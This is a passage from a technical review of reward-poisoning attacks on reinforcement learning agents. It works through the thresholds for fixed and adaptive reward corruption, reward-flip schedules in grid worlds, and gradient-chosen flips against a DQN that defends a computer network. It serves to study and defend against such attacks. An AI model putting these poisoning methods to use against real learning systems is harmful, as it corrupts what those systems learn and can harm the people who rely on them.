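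With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of the four states before the goal are 0.9, 0.71, 0.539 and 0.385 from right to left. An agent in the leftmost state that walks into the wall once and then heads for the goal gets $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.385 = 0.247$, so the gap between the values of the two actions there is 0.1385. This is the smallest gap in the chain and the only one the attacker has to overcome. The lower threshold is $0.05 \times 0.1385 = 0.0069$ and the upper one is $0.95 \times 0.1385 = 0.132$, as Zhang and colleagues report.

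They tested the fixed attack from the proof, which always makes the same change to the reward for a given state and action, and a hand-built adaptive attack. The adaptive attack has its own guarantee, which requires a bound large enough to allow every change the attack needs to make. They estimated this third threshold to be 1 by simulation. They also used TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, to search for better attacks. They measured each attack by the average number of steps, out of 100,000, on which the agent's greedy policy was not the target policy.

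| Attack | $\Delta$ | Steps without the target policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Adaptive, hand-built | 1 | 30.4 |
| Adaptive, refined with TD3 | 1 | 13 |

The larger bound does not explain most of this difference. When Zhang and colleagues searched for the best fixed attack at bounds from 0.1 to 1, raising the bound helped only a little. But the adaptive attacks became much less effective as the bound shrank, and at $\Delta = 0.1$ they were no better than fixed ones.

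At 0.1, all the attacks still made the agent follow the target policy on most steps. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their upper thresholds are not tight. The chain's rewards determine the exact threshold for the fixed attack. Under the target policy the agent walks into the wall forever, which is worth $-0.1/(1-0.9) = -1$, while heading for the goal is worth 0.385. The attack has to close this difference of 1.385. Raising the reward for hitting the wall by $\Delta$ adds $10\Delta$ to the first value, and lowering each of the four rewards on the way to the goal by $\Delta$ subtracts $3.44\Delta$ from the second. The attacker therefore needs $\Delta > 1.385/13.44 = 0.103$.

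A change of 0.132 is more than a fixed attack needs to hold the policy permanently, but 0.1 is slightly too little. An attack limited to 0.1 may still hold the policy for much of a 100,000-step run, because the agent rarely returns to the leftmost state, where it could correct its estimates.

The agents in this experiment used a constant step size of $\alpha = 0.9$, which violates the conditions of the theorems. This matters little for the fixed attack, because the chain's moves and rewards are deterministic and the table converges with no noise to average out. The speed of the adaptive attack does depend on the step size, because a change of $\delta$ in the reward moves the agent's estimate by $\alpha\delta$ in one update. With a step size of 0.1, the attacker would need a change nine times as large to move the estimate equally far.

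### Why fixed attacks are slow

The target policy moves right in three of the four states, so a fixed attack has to make moving right look best there. Once the agent has learned this, it moves left in those states only when it explores. In the experiment it explores on 10% of steps and picks each direction half the time, so it moves left with a probability of 0.05. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the agent starts next to the goal and has to reach the far end before it can learn anything about the wall. It usually reaches the goal first and has to start again.

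They describe the expected journey time by a recursion. If $D_k$ is the expected number of steps to get from the state $k$ places left of the start to the next state on the left, then

$$D_0 = \frac{1}{0.05} = 20, \qquad D_k = 20 + 19\,D_{k-1}$$

The factor of 19 is the ratio of rightward to leftward moves. In the five-state chain, reaching the leftmost state takes $20 + 400 + 7{,}620 = 8{,}040$ steps on average, close to the 9,430 steps that the fixed attack needed. With six states it takes about 153,000 steps, and with seven about 2.9 million. This is the exponential growth in the theory. A larger $\Delta$ does not remove it, because the agent must still reach the leftmost state by chance.

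An adaptive attacker can avoid the wait by rewarding leftward moves until the agent reaches the wall, teaching it to stay there, and then making rightward moves look best again in the other states. A fixed attack cannot do this because it always changes the reward for a given move the same way. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the difference on chains of 3 to 12 states with a bound of 2, where the time needed grew in proportion to chain length for the adaptive attacks and roughly exponentially for the best fixed attack they found.

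### Falsified costs and the robust region

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, analysed fixed attacks on Q-learning. Their agent minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, which only reverses the signs. They call an attack stealthy if it always falsifies the cost of a given state and action in the same way, and show that the learned values then converge to within $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change of the correct ones. From this they derive a robust region around the true costs, within which no falsification can teach the agent the attacker's policy.

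Huang and Zhu's example is a hydroelectric reservoir with three water levels and a valve that the agent can open or shut. The discount factor is 0.8. At the highest level, the long-run cost is 8.71 if the agent shuts the valve and −26.61 if it opens it, a gap of 35.32. The attacker wants the valve shut at that level, which would make the reservoir overflow. They calculate that the attacker must change some cost by at least 3.532. This equals $(1-0.8)/2 \times 35.32$, the lower threshold of Zhang and colleagues, who extended the guarantee to attacks that change over time.

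Huang and Zhu also give an exact condition, which shows how cautious this figure is. The agent learns the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ if and only if, under the falsified rewards, deviating from it for one step is worse in every state than following it:

$$\tilde r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde V^{\pi^\dagger}(s')\big] < \tilde V^{\pi^\dagger}(s) \quad\text{for every } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)$$

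In the reservoir, the attacker's best option is to lower the cost of shutting the valve at the highest level by $\Delta$ and raise all the other costs by $\Delta$. Because this task never ends, shifting all costs equally doesn't affect decisions, so the attack is equivalent to lowering the cost of that one action by $2\Delta$. The attacker needs $2\Delta > 35.32$, or a bound of about 17.7, which is five times the radius of the robust region. An attacker who can falsify only the cost of that one action must change it by more than 35.3.

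Restricting where the attacker can act may not help if the size of the changes is unlimited. Huang and Zhu show that an attacker who falsifies costs only at the highest level can make the agent open the valve at both lower levels, whatever the true costs are. The attacker sets the cost of the highest level so high that the agent drains the reservoir to avoid it.

### Large changes that leave the policy alone

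Exceeding the upper threshold gives the attacker the power to change the policy, but a large change does not necessarily do so. Zhang and colleagues point to potential-based shaping, for which they cite a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Designers use it to speed up learning without changing the best policy. They assign a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

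to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along any path the discounted additions cancel, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once, at the same discount, with a minus sign. Only the potential of the first state remains, provided that the potential is zero where the episode ends. The result is

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so all the action gaps stay the same.

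In the earlier example, the agent can collect 1 in state A or wait and collect 2 in state B. If B has a potential of 10 and A has none, the reward for waiting rises from 0 to 9 and the reward in B falls from 2 to −8. Waiting is still worth $9 + 0.9 \times (-8) = 1.8$. These changes of 9 and 10 do not change the policy, but lowering the reward in B by 0.9 without compensating for it in A would.

Shaping can still affect training. The agent has to learn $Q - \Phi$ instead of $Q$, so estimates that start at zero may begin closer to the correct values or further from them, depending on the potential. A badly chosen potential could therefore delay learning.

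Reward clipping can also make otherwise harmless shaping change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent in the example clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1, and the true rewards are half as large, so that it can collect 0.5 in A or wait for 1 in B. Without shaping, waiting is worth 0.9, so the agent waits. With the same potential of 10, the rewards for waiting and for B become 9 and −9, which the agent clips to 1 and −1. Waiting is then worth only $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, so the agent takes the 0.5.

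### Limits on which rewards the attacker can create

So far, the attacker could change each reward separately and push it outside its normal range. Without these freedoms, the attacker cannot make the agent learn some target policies.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, require falsified rewards to stay between 0 and 1, like the true ones. Their attacker changes a reward only when the agent departs from the target action. They prove that, under these constraints, the attacker cannot impose some target policies by changing rewards alone.

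In a two-step task, for example, suppose the target action gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to a state where the next target action also gives 0.1. Another action leads to a state where the target action gives 1. The attacker can lower the immediate reward for this other action to 0, but choosing it still gives a total reward of 1, compared with 0.2 for following the target policy. To guarantee success under these rules, Rangi and colleagues' attacker also has to replace some of the agent's actions. If rewards have no limits, changing them is enough, and the total change need only grow with the square root of the number of episodes.

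An agent that rejects rewards outside the known range therefore removes some of the attacker's options. If all true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent would also detect any sign flip of a nonzero reward.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a different restriction. In a linear Markov decision process, a list of numerical features describes each state-action pair, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of these features. The attacker can change the weights, but changing a feature's weight changes the expected reward of every state-action pair with that feature.

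They call a process attackable if the attacker can make the agent follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This criterion concerns total corruption, whereas $\Delta$ limits each change. To test whether a process is attackable, they solve an optimisation problem to find weights that leave the rewards for target actions unchanged and make each target action better than every alternative by the largest possible margin $\epsilon$, in every state that the target policy visits. The process is attackable if and only if this margin is positive.

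For example, suppose an episode lasts one step and starts in either of two states. The target action has features $(1,0)$ and a reward of 0.2 in the first state, and features $(0,1)$ and a reward of 0.8 in the second. These two rewards fix both weights. If another action in the first state has features $(0.5, 0.5)$, its reward must be 0.5, and the attacker cannot lower it below 0.2 without also changing the reward for a target action. A table has no such protection because every state-action pair has its own feature.

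Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues relate their result to the tabular case. With one feature per state-action pair and a per-step bound, they obtain a margin of

$$\epsilon = \frac{2}{1+\gamma}\,(\Delta - \Delta_3)$$

where $\Delta_3$ is the upper threshold of Zhang and colleagues. This is the margin by which the fixed attack in the earlier proof makes the target action win. It should not be read as an exact boundary for tabular learners, since the chain calculation gives a working attack at 0.103, below the threshold of 0.132.

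They also tested their criterion on three simulated control tasks: Half-Cheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum. They used a separate algorithm to learn linear features for each task, then attacked agents in the resulting linear models for up to 20,000 episodes. An attack counted as successful if the agent's policy approached the target. The table shows how often the outcome matched the prediction.

| Task | Predicted attackable: attack succeeded | Predicted robust: attack failed |
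|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The predictions are good, but they depend on the learned features as much as on the tasks. The same task was classified as attackable with some sets of features and robust with others. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no guarantee for the original, non-linear environment. Their published Half-Cheetah curves are for LSVI-UCB, an algorithm designed for linear processes, so the results provide little direct evidence about DQNs.

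### What carries over to neural networks

The proof that values stay within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ relies on the fact that, in a table, raising one reward can raise other entries through the Bellman equation but never lower them. A network that shares weights among states does not have this property.

*Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) gives an example with a much simpler approximator than a network. The learner estimates the long-run cost of a fixed policy in a random walk over 20 states, with $\gamma = 0.9$. It fits a three-parameter quadratic curve to the states instead of keeping a table. When the attacker falsifies the cost in state 20 only, from 1 to 20, the estimates change across the whole walk.

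The effect is easy to calculate for TD(1), the version of their algorithm that converges to the best-fitting curve. With a table, the falsified cost would raise the estimate by about 71 in state 20, by 0.16 in state 7 and by 0.02 in state 1. With the quadratic curve, the estimate rises by about 51 in state 20 and by 8 in state 1, but it falls in some states, such as state 7, where it drops by nearly 6, even though the attacker only raised a cost.

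Huang and Zhu still prove a bound for this kind of learner. The root-mean-square change in the estimates, with each state weighted by how often the agent visits it, is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the root-mean-square falsification. In the example, that limit is about 42 and the actual change is about 19. Because the bound limits an average, estimates for rarely visited states can change by more. The bound also assumes linear features and a fixed policy, so it does not apply to a DQN, which has a non-linear network and keeps changing its policy as it learns.

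For a fixed attack, part of the tabular result does survive. The exact Q-values of the corrupted decision process lie within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones, whatever kind of learner tries to estimate them. If a network ends up within $e$ of these exact values, the best action remains the greedy one wherever the action gap is larger than

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma} + 2e$$

In practice nobody knows $e$ for a DQN, and the attack itself may increase it.

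Even without approximation errors, the thresholds would be of little use in many of the tasks on which researchers test DQNs. In CartPole with $\gamma = 0.99$, a single wrong push to a well-balanced pole barely reduces the return, because the agent can correct it on the next step. The smallest action gap is therefore close to zero, and so is the lower threshold. When the pole is about to fall, one push might decide between an immediate end and 500 steps of balancing, a gap of about 98, which puts the upper threshold at about 98 too. The bound of 5 that Xu and colleagues chose for CartPole lies between the two thresholds, where the theory can't predict whether a bound is large enough. Only experiments can show that, such as theirs or the attack on a CartPole DQN that Zhang and colleagues added in an appendix.

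## Flipping goal rewards at different rates and times: a grid world

*Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2021) tests flip schedules most directly, varying both the flip probability and the start of the attack. The learner is tabular SARSA, which, unlike a DQN, has no network or replay buffer. Its target is $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the highest Q-value in the next state. SARSA therefore learns the value of the agent's current behaviour, including its random exploratory moves.

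### The grids and the attacker

The agent moved through 50 randomly generated 20×20 grids with obstacles. In each grid, the goals lay 20 to 25 steps from the start and gave rewards of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. All other steps gave 0. On 10% of moves, the agent slipped in a direction it had not chosen. An episode ended at a goal or after 500 steps. The learning rate was 0.125. The discount factor was 0.95, so a reward of 1 at the end of a 20-step route was worth 0.38 at the start, and a reward of 0.25 was worth 0.09.

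The attacker watches the rewards and flips each nonzero one with probability $p$, without knowing anything about the agent. This takes at most one flip per episode, far fewer than in CartPole. Xu and colleagues say full flips require so much corruption because they also change the rewards for the behaviour the attacker wants to teach. This doesn't happen in the grids, where the attacker wants the agent to stay away from the goals, because an agent that does so receives only zeros, which flipping doesn't change.

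In the first set of experiments, the agent explored at a fixed rate, and the attack began at episode 1,000, after the agent had learned a route to a goal. Majadas and colleagues tried $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, with $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and softmax exploration (the Boltzmann rule from the CartPole experiment of Wang and colleagues), with temperatures over the same range. In the second set, $\epsilon$ fell steadily from 1 to 0 over 5,000 episodes, and the attack began either at the start or at episode 1,000. The results are averages over all the grids and ten runs per configuration.

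### Damage at different flip rates

At $p = 0.3$, every $\epsilon$-greedy agent with a fixed exploration rate performed worst in the first few episodes of the attack. The agents that explored little then partly recovered, but the softmax agents did not. Above $p = 0.4$, all the learned policies failed. Agents with $\epsilon$ above 0.7 still reached a goal occasionally, but they behaved almost randomly even without an attack.

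Agents with decaying exploration did better, even when the attack began at the start. Below $p = 0.3$, they needed only a few more steps to reach a goal than the best policy. At 0.3 and 0.4, their policies got worse once exploration became rare, and at 0.5 or above, they were lost in every episode.

In theory, flipping rewards evenly at any rate $p$ below 0.5 should not change the best policy. The agents with decaying exploration came close to this limit, but those with fixed exploration collapsed well below it.

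### Why several flips in a row matter

Majadas and colleagues consider consecutive flips the main reason for an attack's success. The effect is easiest to see in the last step before a goal, ignoring slips. The episode ends there, so the target is simply the reward. If the agent has learned the correct value $r$, each flip moves the estimate one eighth of the way towards $-r$, and after $k$ flips in a row it is

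$$Q_k = -r + 2r\,(0.875)^k$$

This gives $0.75r$ after one flip, $0.34r$ after three, $0.03r$ after five and $-0.10r$ after six. From the sixth flip on, an action with a value of zero looks better than entering the goal.

The same number of flips does less damage when spread out. If the attacker flips every third reward, the estimate never falls below $0.24r$, however long the attack lasts. Random flips with $p = 0.3$ are slightly less frequent, but some come in runs.

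A single true reward would raise the estimate from $-0.10r$ to $0.04r$, but by then the agent takes the step that would earn it only at random. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and four directions, that happens on 2.5% of its visits to the cell. An estimate that is too high gets corrected because the agent keeps going to the goal and collecting flipped rewards, but one that is too low can persist for a long time. The theoretical threshold of 0.5 does not account for this asymmetry because it assumes that the agent keeps sampling every action.

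Fewer than six flips in a row can make the estimate negative, because earlier random flips have usually lowered it already. If the agent keeps visiting the goal, the estimate for the last step averages $(1-2p)r$. The table shows how many flips in a row make it negative, starting from that average.

| Flip probability $p$ | Average estimate | Flips in a row needed | Chance that the next visits bring them |
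|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.8r$ | 5 | 0.001% |
| 0.2 | $0.6r$ | 4 | 0.16% |
| 0.3 | $0.4r$ | 3 | 2.7% |
| 0.4 | $0.2r$ | 2 | 16% |

An event with a 2.7% chance will almost certainly happen at least once in several hundred visits to the goal, so serious damage at $p = 0.3$ and collapse above 0.4 are about what one would expect.

Performance can fall before any estimate turns negative. Suppose the agent has learned that stepping aside and coming back before entering the goal is worth $0.90r$. After one flip, entering the goal directly seems worth only $0.75r$, so a greedy agent steps aside. When it comes back, stepping aside still looks better, so the agent steps aside again. Each round trip lowers the two estimates involved by less than 1%, so without slips or exploration the agent would go back and forth about 30 times before entering the goal. Discounting would then reduce that episode's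 reward by more than 90%. Slips would usually end the loop earlier, but such loops may explain why performance fell so soon after the attack began.

All these figures depend on the learning rate, although Majadas and colleagues call their settings classical and expect the results to generalise. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would take 69 flips in a row instead of six to turn a correct estimate negative, and 34 starting from the average estimate at $p = 0.3$. A slower learner should therefore withstand $p = 0.3$ almost indefinitely, though it would also take longer to learn the route.

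### Why flipping every goal reward costs least

Majadas and colleagues measure the attacker's effort by the number of flips. At $p = 0.3$, the attacker needed more than 1,000 flips to destroy the policies with the highest exploration rates. At $p = 0.7$, fewer than 400 were enough, and flipping every goal reward took the fewest.

Once the agent stops reaching goals, the attacker has no more rewards to flip, so the number of flips stops rising. If the attacker flips every reward, the last step's estimate turns negative after six visits and six flips. At $p = 0.7$ its expected value turns negative after ten visits, which bring seven flips on average. At $p = 0.3$ the expected value stays positive, so the attacker has to wait for a run of flips and makes many others in the meantime. A thousand flips at that rate take about 3,300 visits to a goal, while 400 flips at $p = 0.7$ take about 570.

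How many flips this saves is uncertain, because the paper's flip counts are hard to reconcile. The count of more than 1,000 is for the agents that explored most, while the count of fewer than 400 excludes agents with exploration rates above 0.6, since they reached goals at random. Majadas and colleagues also write that a few flips considerably affect the agents that explore most and that those that explore little need more, which seems to conflict with the 1,000 flips for high exploration rates. In their conclusion, they report "fewer than 400" flips for attacking every episode, but in their results section they report that figure for $p = 0.7$ and write that attacking every episode took only half as many.

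They also treat making few flips as a way to avoid detection. But no true reward in these grids is negative, so a simple range check would detect the first flip. To stay hidden, an attacker would need a different kind of corruption, such as reducing a goal's reward to a small positive amount.

### Exploration and robustness

Majadas and colleagues conclude that agents with low exploration rates are more robust. They argue that these agents reach a goal more often and so still receive more positive rewards than negative ones. But at $p = 0.3$, an average of 70% of goal rewards are true whatever the agent's exploration rate. Frequent visits can still help by giving the agent more chances to correct an estimate after a run of flips.

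SARSA's update rule may also contribute. Suppose that after several flips, entering the goal from a neighbouring cell has an estimated value of −0.5, while the other three actions there have a value of 0. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the agent enters the goal by chance on 10% of visits, so SARSA learns an average value of −0.05 for the cell. It passes 95% of this back to the actions that lead there, and the agent learns to avoid the whole neighbourhood of the goal. Q-learning would value the cell at 0, the value of its best action. A DQN also uses the maximum, so it probably does not share this disadvantage of exploration.

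Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Majadas and colleagues measured the agents' performance during training, when random moves lengthen the route even if the greedy policy is intact.

The effect of having no exploration is less clear. They report that $p = 0.3$ destroys the policy of an agent that never explores, yet they recommend low exploration rates without making an exception for zero. The experiments with decaying exploration also suggest that zero is a bad choice, since at $p = 0.3$ and 0.4 the policies got worse as exploration faded. A purely greedy agent cannot correct a negative estimate for entering the goal while another action in the cell looks better. Even if it slips into the goal and receives a true reward, it credits the reward to the action it chose. A small but nonzero exploration rate is therefore probably the safest fixed setting for this learner, though an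 agent that explores too little may also settle for a poor route before any attack begins.

Majadas and colleagues recommend decaying exploration when rewards may be unreliable. An agent that moves at random early in training reaches goals whatever its estimates are, so it keeps collecting rewards that can correct them. It therefore comes closer to meeting the assumption behind the theoretical threshold. The attacker also has to flip more rewards, because the agent keeps reaching the goal.

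The comparison between fixed and decaying exploration is not quite fair. At episode 1,000, an agent with decaying exploration still moves at random on 80% of steps, so an attack that starts then disturbs a policy the agent rarely follows yet. An agent with a fixed $\epsilon$ of 0.1 already follows its policy on nearly every step. A better test would start the attack after both agents had stopped improving, then compare their policies with exploration turned off.

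Softmax did worse than $\epsilon$-greedy, probably because flips made its choices more random, as in CartPole. Suppose that, in the cell next to a goal with a reward of 1, entering the goal is worth 1 and each of the other three actions is worth 0.90. At a temperature of 0.1, a softmax agent enters the goal 47% of the time. Flips with $p = 0.3$ multiply the gap between the values by 0.4, which lowers that share to 33%, not far above the 25% of random choice. An $\epsilon$-greedy agent with $\epsilon = 0.1$ enters the goal 92.5% of the time in both cases, because the order of the values has not changed. However, the softmax agents kept reaching at least one goal by chance, so the attacker had to make more flips.

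### What a replay buffer would change

A DQN with a replay buffer should be much less sensitive to short runs of flips. If its buffer holds 100,000 transitions and the agent reaches a goal every 25 steps, the buffer contains about 4,000 goal rewards, and six flips in a row make up 0.15% of them. With random flips at $p = 0.3$, the flipped share of these rewards would nearly always stay between 28% and 32%, so the network would learn from a stable mixture in which most rewards are true. Wang and colleagues found only a moderate loss for a DQN in CartPole at this flip rate, which fits this account, although CartPole gives a reward at every step.

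The buffer also weakens the asymmetry between high and low estimates. A SARSA agent that avoids the goal stops learning about it, but a DQN keeps training on the true rewards from earlier visits, so it could recover from a bad estimate without returning to the goal.

An attacker who flips every goal reward after the buffer has filled would need about 2,000 flips to make half of the stored goal rewards false. The table-based agent's estimate turned negative after six flips. But once the DQN had stopped reaching goals, each failed episode would add 500 transitions with a reward of 0, so 200 failed episodes would replace the entire buffer, including every true goal reward.

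Neural networks can also suddenly lose behaviour they had learned, a weakness that a table lacks. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) describes this happening in DQNs even with a replay buffer and a target network. One reason is that the Q-values of different actions in a state are often very similar, so an update can make the values more accurate overall but the policy worse. In a grid without slips, 20 steps from a goal with a reward of 1, moving towards the goal is worth 0.377 and moving away from it 0.341. Flips with $p = 0.3$ reduce the gap from about 0.037 to 0.015. A network with errors of about 0.015 could lose the route even though the flipped rewards still favour it.

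How exploration affects a DQN's robustness to reward flips is an open question. *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) compares $\epsilon$-greedy DQNs with networks that explore through random noise in their weights. Behzadan and Munir trained both on three Atari games, then changed the pixels the trained agents saw. The noisy networks lost less performance in all three games. Behzadan and Munir suggest that the noise makes it harder to transfer an attack from a copy of the network to the original. Flipping rewards doesn't require such a copy, so the noise might not help against it.

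Majadas and colleagues planned to extend their study to Atari games. Their later work on deep learners, *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2024), uses DQNs in CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot, but the attacks change the observations of trained agents. The paper proposes a detector that groups normal transitions into clusters and raises an alarm when a new transition lies too far from the nearest cluster centre. Each transition includes its reward, so the detector could in principle detect flips too. Majadas and colleagues say it covers reward attacks, but they did not test any. The detector needs a trained policy and a set of clean transitions before it can work, so it could not protect an agent whose rewards had been false from the first episode.

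## Flipping the rewards that raise the loss most: a double DQN that defends a network

In the grid world, the attacker flipped rewards at random. Han and colleagues instead let the attacker inspect the learner's errors and choose flips that should increase them. Their 2018 study is an early test of reward flips on a deep Q-learner. Behzadan and Munir, in their review of the field that year, list no other attack on rewards during training.

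### The task

The learner is a double DQN with prioritised replay that defends an emulated computer network of 32 nodes and 48 links. A central controller can see and reconfigure the whole network. An intruder starts with three nodes and spreads from node to node towards one critical server.

At each step the agent sees 80 binary values showing which nodes the intruder has compromised and which links are on. It then chooses one of 68 actions: isolate and patch any of the 32 nodes, reconnect any of them, place the server at one of three locations, or do nothing. The reward depends on whether the server has fallen, how many nodes can still reach it, how many nodes the intruder holds, the penalty for moving the server, and whether the action was valid. The reward varies in size, and so does the effect of flipping it, although a survey by Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), *Challenges and Countermeasures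 for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls the reward binary.

Without an attack, the agent learned to isolate four nodes in a particular order, which kept 21 nodes uncompromised and connected to the server.

### How the attacker chooses a reward

For each transition in the batch that the agent has drawn, the attacker calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in the reward. The loss is the squared TD error, and the reward enters the TD error $\delta$ with a coefficient of 1, so this gradient is

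$$\frac{\partial\,\delta^2}{\partial r} = 2\delta$$

Averaging over the batch divides every gradient by the same number, so it doesn't change their order. The attacker considers only transitions whose reward and gradient have opposite signs, and flips the reward of the one with the largest gradient. In effect, the rule picks the transition with the largest TD error among those whose error and reward have opposite signs. The attacker needs the network's current estimates, so the attack is white-box and, strictly speaking, adaptive, although it does not aim at any particular change in behaviour.

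Suppose a transition has a reward of 0.5 and a TD error of −0.2. The flip lowers the reward by 1, so the error becomes −1.2 and its square rises from 0.04 to 1.44. In general, a flip changes the squared error by

$$(\delta - 2r)^2 - \delta^2 = 4r\,(r-\delta)$$

Han and colleagues justify the sign condition by saying that a flip lowers the loss when the reward and the gradient have the same sign. The formula shows that this is true only if the TD error is also larger in size than the reward. The table gives four cases for a reward of 0.5.

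| TD error before | TD error after | Squared error before | Squared error after | Allowed by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −1.2 | 0.04 | 1.44 | yes |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | no |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | no |
| 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | no |

The second flip would raise the loss sixteenfold, but the rule forbids it. The rule is mistaken because it uses a gradient, which predicts the effect of small changes, to judge a change of $2|r|$. In the first case, the gradient predicts that the loss will rise by 0.4, but it actually rises by 1.4.

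The rule can also choose badly among the flips it allows, because it does not account for the size of the reward. Suppose one transition has a reward of 0.1 and an error of −0.5, and another has a reward of 0.9 and an error of −0.2. The rule flips the first, which adds 0.24 to the squared error, although flipping the second would add 3.96. Ranking transitions by $r(r-\delta)$ would find the flip that raises the loss most, and it requires no more information or computation.

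### The budget and the result

Han and colleagues allowed between 1 and 5 flips per training iteration and capped the total at 5% of the agent's experiences. These two limits may conflict. If the agent trains on one batch for every 4 steps, as in the Atari set-up, one flip per batch amounts to 25% of its experiences. The attacker would have to skip most batches or stop after a fifth of training. With five flips per batch, it would reach the cap after 4% of training. If the attack stops early, the agent can learn from true rewards for the rest of training.

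The flips raised the agent's loss and delayed its learning, but it still learned the optimal actions, which had preserved 21 nodes in the unattacked run. Han and colleagues call the delay potentially significant but don't quantify it. They ran each set of experiments 15 to 25 times. The training length they chose let the unattacked agent's reward stabilise well before the end, so the attacked agent had time to catch up. With a shorter run, the same delay might have left it with a bad policy.

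### Why a higher loss need not change the policy

Part of the rise in loss may be an artefact of how the loss is calculated. Suppose a batch of 32 transitions all have rewards of 0.5 and TD errors of −0.2, which gives an average loss of 0.04. Flipping one reward raises the average to 0.084, and flipping five raises it to 0.26. The network has not changed yet, so its estimates are as good as before, but the loss now compares some of them with false targets. Han and colleagues also plot the cumulative loss, which retains any early excess for the rest of training, so a higher curve at the end does not mean that the final network is worse.

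Even a real increase in error may leave the greedy policy unchanged. If the true values of two actions are 0.9 and 0.5 and the network underestimates the first by 0.3, the greedy action is still the right one. But if the true values are 0.52 and 0.50, underestimating the first by 0.03 reverses the choice, although the squared error is a hundred times smaller. An attacker who looks for large errors may therefore miss the states where small errors would change the policy.

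Han and colleagues do not explain why the policy survived. The low flip rate probably helped, since random flips at 5% would shrink the average rewards by only a tenth. But the attacker's rule may also have protected the agent. When the reward and the TD error have opposite signs, the flip makes the error larger without changing its sign. The agent still lowers its estimate, but by too much. The rule excludes the other three cases in the table, where a flip would turn an upward correction into a downward one.

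The difference is greatest at the start of training, when the estimates are close to zero, so most TD errors are close to the rewards. For example, in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, a later paper by the same team, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) give the agent a reward of −1 when the intruder takes the critical server. If the agent's estimate was 0, the TD error is −1. Flipping the reward changes the error to +1, so the agent learns that losing the server is good, but the squared error is 1 in both cases. An attacker who only wants to raise the loss gains nothing from this flip, and the rule does not allow it.

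The rule also limits how far repeated flips can push an estimate. For example, if a table-based learner has a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 0.5, and an estimate 0.2 above the true target, the first flip lowers the estimate by 0.12, to 0.08 above the target. The second lowers it by 0.108, to 0.028 below. The TD error calculated from the true reward is now positive, so the rule no longer allows a flip, and true rewards bring the estimate back up. However long the attack lasts, the estimate cannot fall more than 0.1 below a fixed target. In the grid world, by contrast, random flips could hit the same reward many times in a row and drive its estimate below zero.

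A DQN has no such guarantee. Its targets move, and updates on other transitions can raise an estimate above its target again, which makes the reward eligible for another flip. Random outcomes can also make rewards eligible. The defender's detector finds only 90% of compromised nodes, so the same action can lead to better or worse readings, and some TD errors will be negative even when the estimate is right on average. The attacker could therefore keep disturbing the same estimates until the budget ran out, which would be consistent with a long delay followed by recovery.

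### What prioritised replay may do

With prioritised replay, a flip affects both the current update and the chance that the agent draws the transition again. In the earlier example, the flip increases the size of the TD error from 0.2 to 1.2. With Schaul and colleagues' exponent of 0.6, the agent then draws the transition about 2.9 times as often. Whether this helps the attacker depends on where the false reward is stored.

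If the attacker changed only the batch's copy, the stored transition keeps its true reward but has a priority based on the false error. The agent therefore replays it sooner, with the true reward, and can correct the overshoot. In this case, the damage would not last as long with prioritised replay.

If the attacker writes the flipped reward back to the buffer, the agent replays the false transition more often instead. Even with Schaul and colleagues' correction at its starting setting, the false transition would have about 11 times the total influence of the original, because the agent draws it more often and its error is six times as large. This extra influence lasts only until the network has moved towards the false target or new transitions have pushed the false one out of the buffer. Meanwhile, the attacker's rule would not flip the reward back, because the stored reward of −0.5 and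 the error of −1.2 have the same sign.

Prioritised replay also gives the attacker more of the large TD errors that the rule tends to select. Han and colleagues left the effect of prioritised replay on their attacks to future work.

### Flipped rewards and falsified states

Because the flips only delayed learning, Han and colleagues tried a second attack that falsifies the agent's observations. In every transition, the attacker reports one healthy node as compromised and one compromised node as healthy, choosing the pair that most reduces the Q-value of the action the agent would take next. This lowered the average number of preserved nodes from 21 to 3.3. For A3C, an actor-critic algorithm that learns a policy alongside its value estimates, the number fell from 20 to 4.9.

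These results don't show that false rewards are generally less dangerous than false observations. The attacker that falsified observations altered every experience and targeted the agent's preferred action. The attacker that flipped rewards could alter at most 5% of experiences and targeted the loss. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to give both attackers the same budget and let the reward attacker choose flips by their effect on the action gap.

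The 2019 follow-up, which used a larger network of 100 nodes, did not settle the matter. It considered tampering with about 5% of rewards, again selected by the gradient of the loss, and three ways of altering observations. The team chose an attack on observations because it had worked best in preliminary experiments, but they did not publish those results.

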